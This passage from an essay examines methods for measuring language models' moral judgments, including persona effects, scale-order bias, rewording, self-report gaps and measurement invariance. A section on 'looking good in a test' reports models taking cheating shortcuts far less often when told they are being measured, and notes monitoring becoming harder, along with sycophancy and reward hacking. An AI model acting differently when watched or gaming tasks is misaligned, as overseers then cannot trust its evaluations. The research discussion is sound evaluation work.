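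*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found a much larger gap in moral choices. The researchers described to six models someone who sees a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They then asked three questions: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time to the first and third questions, but only about half the time to the second. The models also mentioned loyalty more often when explaining their predictions of what people do.

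The models' decisions therefore don't copy their expectations of how people behave. But the decisions could copy the majority's moral opinion, because many people who think it right to report a brother's burglary wouldn't do it. To test this, the researchers would have needed a fourth question, about whether most people would *say* that reporting is right.

Comparing a model's own ratings with its estimates of people's ratings could be more informative where those estimates are wrong. GPT-4.5 estimated that people would rate reading in church at 2.73, but their average was 6.43. If its own rating were also about 2.7, the two answers would probably have the same source, whereas a rating nearer 6 would probably have a different one. Researchers would have to compare each model with people rather than with other models, because Strimling and colleagues found that the models tended to make the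 same mistakes.

When a model's own rating of an event differs from its estimate of the majority's rating, researchers could subtract the estimate from the model's rating. If the model gives more weight to rules than it estimates most people do, the difference should be larger for events that involve rule-breaking. The difference should also help predict the model's choices in new cases.

A defender of the method could reply that it doesn't matter where a model's priorities came from. People learn values from their communities too, and a model that always judges as the majority does gives each consideration the same weight the majority does. This is a good reply if those weights also apply to the model's other judgments and choices. If they appear only when somebody asks for a moral verdict, the ratings reflect a narrower habit of answering such questions as the majority would.

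*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models used base rates (how common something is in a group) in their own estimates. But when they read about "Person X", who had reasoned similarly about gender and professions, they rated this person unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. People show the same inconsistency. A model could likewise condemn the nurse by a standard that has little influence on its own conduct.

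### Answering as a character

A model learns from text by many kinds of writers and can imitate most of them. Fine-tuning gives it a default character, the helpful assistant, but a prompt can give it another. If a prompt begins "You are a nurse", the model may invent a nurse with her own opinions, such as what she thinks of hospital rules, and give her ratings instead of the assistant's.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Qwen 3 32B roles such as nutritionist and then asked it about itself. It normally still described itself as a language model. When they steered its internal activity away from the default assistant, it often answered as a human with an invented past, which in one case included time in Chicago, New York and Berlin. Ratings based on such a past would reveal little about how the model judges events in its usual role.

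To check whether a model is answering as itself or in a role, researchers could ask it to explain each rating and score the explanation on the scale used in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). An explanation scores 0 or 1 if the model identifies as itself and shows no sign of the role, 2 if it identifies as itself but has some of the role's attributes, and 3 if it plays the role fully. Researchers could analyse ratings whose explanations score 3 separately. The paper's title indicates that the default assistant also differs between languages, so English and Japanese prompts without a role may not give the same baseline.

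Researchers can also change the role on purpose. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) asked models moral questions with no role, as someone from China, and as someone from the United States. In the nurse's case, researchers could have a model rate all four versions of the story in each of several roles. Being told that it is a baker or a land surveyor gives a model no obvious reason to care more or less about hospital rules. If the effect of the broken rule stayed near 3.0 points in all of these roles, it would be hard to attribute to any one character. If it varied from 1.0 to 5.0, the effect would depend heavily on the assigned role.

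Some roles should change the ratings, as personality descriptions did in the CoRE benchmark. A model that judged the nurse the same way when playing a police officer as when playing an anarchist would be playing at least one of them badly. The useful comparison is therefore between roles unrelated to the values in question.

The assistant may itself be a character, in which case no prompt can reveal what the model values when it isn't playing one. But for most purposes, the assistant's values are the ones that matter. A hospital that uses a model to check drug records, for example, needs to know how the assistant weighs rules against patients' needs. The result may not hold, however, after a user has talked the model into another role.

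### Wording, scales and the order of options

A model may tend to pick the last option on a list or agree with any statement it is given. If such a habit shifted all ratings equally, it wouldn't affect the difference between two versions of an event. However, a model may rely on habit more in cases that are hard for it.

Suppose the model in the two-by-two experiment finds only one version hard, the one in which the nurse breaks the rule and the patient gets his medicine. Its unbiased rating would be 5.5, but in this version it gives 60% of the weight to that judgment and 40% to whichever end of the scale comes last. With 9 last, its rating is 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.9. With 1 last, it is 3.7. The other three ratings stay the same, but the estimated effects change considerably:

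| Order of the scale | Rating of the hard case | Effect of the rule | Effect of helping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 comes last | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 comes last | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average of both orders | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The model seems to care more about helping than about the rule with one order, and seems to care much more about the rule with the other. Averaging the two nearly recovers the unbiased ratio. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* took the same precaution, giving Schwartz's questionnaire with its options in both orders.

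In recent tests, the order of options often made little difference on average. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in models, uses a scale from −1 to 1. Reversing the options raised the average score by 0.03 for questions with fixed answers and lowered it by 0.03 for open-ended ones, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. These are averages across models, so larger shifts in individual models could have cancelled out.

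Rewording has had less uniform effects. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tested several questionnaires with reworded instructions, keeping the meaning and response options the same. Scores changed relatively little for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini but more for other models, sometimes by amounts that varied with the language. Scores changed most on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Rewording also changed how often models declined to give a score, which could distort a comparison if they declined mainly on the hardest cases.

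Researchers can correct for a model's habit of agreeing by also asking it to rate the opposite statement. Suppose a model's judgment of the nurse is 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, but the model adds a point to its rating of any statement. It will give a 5 to "the act was wrong" and a 5 to "the act was acceptable". Reversing the second score gives 8 − 5 = 3, and the average of 5 and 3 is 4, the model's actual judgment.

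*CAPE* (2025) describes a more complete check for personality questionnaires. It varies the wording of the questions, the instructions, the wording of the options, their order and the model's temperature (how random its answers are). Each of these five has three variants, and the model answers three times per variant, for a total of 45 runs. The framework can also show the model its earlier answers, as in a real conversation. An appraisal study could add this as a condition, because a model that has just judged a clerk harshly for a late form may be stricter with the nurse to stay consistent.

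People's answers also depend on how researchers ask a question, as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges, so it would be unfair to expect models' ratings never to change. The rule's effect only needs to be large compared with the changes that rewording causes. Passing this test would rule out an accident of wording but not the other explanations, because a model that had memorised the approved answer might give the most stable ratings.

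### Looking good in a test

Models tend to describe themselves favourably. In the personality questionnaire used for *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, their scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability were generally higher and less varied than people's.

Those descriptions could be accurate. Developers train models to be agreeable and careful, so a modest self-description might be the false one. To find out, researchers have to compare models' self-descriptions with their behavior.

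For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers did this with measures of behaviour that included sycophancy and reward hacking. The table gives the average correlation between several kinds of prediction and how the models behaved:

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's ratings of itself | 0.04 |
| Other models' ratings of themselves | 0.10 |
| A generic report, not specific to the model | 0.16 |
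| The model's answers to paired comparisons | 0.22 |
| The model's prediction, given examples of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst's prediction, given the same examples | 0.28 |

The paper subtitled *What Language Models Say About Themselves Is Generic* found that a model's ratings of itself were nearly useless, and that it predicted its own behaviour less well than an outside analyst with the same examples did. This is a bigger problem for questionnaires than for appraisals, because a model that rates the nurse isn't describing itself. Paired comparisons also did better than ratings, so it may be worth asking a model which of two versions of the nurse's conduct was worse.

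But a model can also make a good impression by judging other people in an approved way. The nurse's case offers some protection against this, because condemning her looks principled while excusing her looks kind, so neither answer is obviously the flattering one. The model's choice between these impressions might reflect its priorities, or its guess about which one the examiner preferred.

This problem is probably worse if the model knows it is being tested. Researchers can look for signs of that knowledge in the model's written reasoning, but such checks may be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute examines advanced models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

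A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't report how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspected a test might become stricter about rules or more sympathetic to patients.

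peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one task designed to tempt models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative, as they come from a couple of days' work.

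Researchers could add a line to half the prompts in an appraisal study telling the model that it is being measured. If the line lowered every rating by half a point, the effects of the rule and of helping would be unchanged. If it raised the effect of the rule from 3.0 to 4.0, part of the model's strictness would depend on being told that it was being measured.

If the line made no difference, the result would be hard to interpret, since a model like Mythos 5.2 might suspect a test in both conditions. Telling it that this is not a test might not help, because it has no reason to believe that. It would be better to include the nurse's case in ordinary work. For example, researchers could ask the model to sort 200 hospital incident reports by how urgently a manager should look into them, with the four versions of the nurse's case in separate batches. Sorting by urgency is a less direct measure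 than rating wrongness, but it gives the model less reason to think about its own reputation.

### Whether the questions mean the same thing to a model

People answer questions about coping potential by thinking about their savings, friends and health. A chatbot normally faces no consequences after a conversation ends, but it will still give a number. That number may reflect what a typical person could cope with, or how difficult the situation sounds.

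Ratings of goal relevance raise a similar problem because it is unclear whose goals they refer to, and people disagree about whether models have goals of their own. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' reports of how motivated they were to do various tasks with people's expectations of what would motivate humans and models. Together, the two sets of expectations accounted for 43% of the variation in the models' reports, and expectations about humans contributed more. The models may have learned how people talk about motivation and applied it to themselves.

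Some researchers adapt the questions for models. Huang and colleagues, for example, rewrote the instructions for Schwartz's portraits so that a model rated how well each description was "aligned with my approach", instead of how much the person described was like it. This is easier for a model to answer sensibly, but it has the model describe its reasoning and decisions rather than which goals matter to it.

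Psychologists call the technical requirement here measurement invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. In a common model, the rating of question *i* is

rating<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *l*<sub>*i*</sub> × *F* + error,

where *F* is the thing the test should measure, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is a baseline for the question and *l*<sub>*i*</sub>, its loading, is how strongly the answer depends on *F*. Suppose the question "Could you live with the consequences?" has a loading of 0.8 for people and 0.1 for models. A person's low rating would then be good evidence of low coping potential, but a model's low rating would tell us almost nothing. To compare average scores fairly, researchers need both *a* and *l* to be similar in the two groups.

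Ye and colleagues describe a wider, unresolved dispute over whether tests designed for people capture meaningful patterns in models or only show how well models imitate the way people answer. They also accept that models' sensitivity to prompts conflicts with the usual assumption that traits are stable.

In one study, designing questions specifically for models didn't make their self-descriptions accurate, even though their answers were very consistent. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used 300 items about behaviours specific to chatbots, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered every item 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent traits. Then 151 people and a group of language models rated 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended behaviour. The models' self-descriptions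 correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, although the figure for verbosity was 0.40.

Contreras also found that agreement between models can look like confirmation. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used one language model to check another's appraisals could be misled in the same way.

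The doubts about equivalence are less serious for judgments of somebody else's conduct, which is another reason to prefer questions about norms and blame to questions about coping. A model doesn't need goals or a future to compare how wrong two acts were. It does need to understand "wrong" roughly as people do, and researchers can check this with cases on which nearly everyone agrees. They can also compare models with each other without assuming that the scale means the same thing for models as for people, though they would still have to show that it works the same way for each model.

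### Links that follow from the meanings of words

Critics such as Brian Parkinson and Antony Manstead argued that people's reports of their appraisals partly reflect the shared meanings of emotion words. For example, being responsible is part of what most people mean by "guilt", so people who feel guilty might say they were responsible for what happened, whatever had gone on in their minds. Even if they usually say this, it may not show that judging oneself responsible leads to guilt.

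*Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis by Gerard Yeo and Desmond Ong, combined 2,634 results from 309 studies to measure how strongly appraisals and emotions are related. Of the links that theorists had predicted, 75% were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.33. Yeo and Ong also found many links that nobody had predicted, with an average correlation of 0.27.

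A correlation of 0.33 means that one rating accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other (0.33² = 0.11). If the words alone determined people's answers, we might expect a closer match. But unreliable ratings could weaken the correlation even then, so we can't tell from its moderate size whether they did.

The way psychologists collected the data doesn't rule out the objection. *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) lists how each study measured appraisals and emotions. Most used questionnaires for both, and some took both from the same questionnaire. Only a few changed the appraisals experimentally, which is a clearer test of whether appraisals affect emotions.

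Studies of daily life partly address the critics' objections. Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, had 33 people record their appraisals and emotions nine times a day for two weeks. The links between appraisals and emotions that theory predicted were stronger than the others. This makes it less likely that the links exist only in people's memories of dramatic events, but participants still reported their appraisals and emotions in words at the same moment.

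*The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* avoids part of this problem by examining how people felt later. After people appraised an event as advantageous, for example, they tended to feel more pleasant by their next report. The meaning of "advantageous" can't easily explain this later change. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, though, people who judged an event more relevant to their goals didn't become more aroused. Emotions may also influence appraisals. *Emotional reactions to climate change*, a comparison of four European countries, treats the influence as probably running in both directions.

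The objection is stronger for language models because they learn from text. A person has been through some of the events the words describe, and can notice when an experience doesn't fit the usual description. A model could learn that "guilty" goes with "responsible" entirely from how writers use those words. This would also help explain why models' ratings separate emotions much more neatly than people's do.

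Unusual cases could show how much a model relies on such associations. The only survivor of a coach crash may feel guilty while knowing that she did nothing to cause it. Researchers could describe the crash in detail and have a model rate her responsibility, once with the word "guilty" and once without it. If the rating were higher with the word, the increase would come from the word's associations, since the facts of the crash would be the same.

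Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about the event without mentioning emotions. But moral words have associations of their own. "Stole" already implies that an act was wrong, so a model that condemns a nurse who "stole" tablets may have done little more than understand the verb. Researchers should write that she took the tablets from the cupboard and gave them to the patient, and state the rule separately. They could then test a second version with "stole". If breaking the rule affected the ratings with "stole" but hardly affected them without it, the effect would be poor evidence that the model gives weight to rules.
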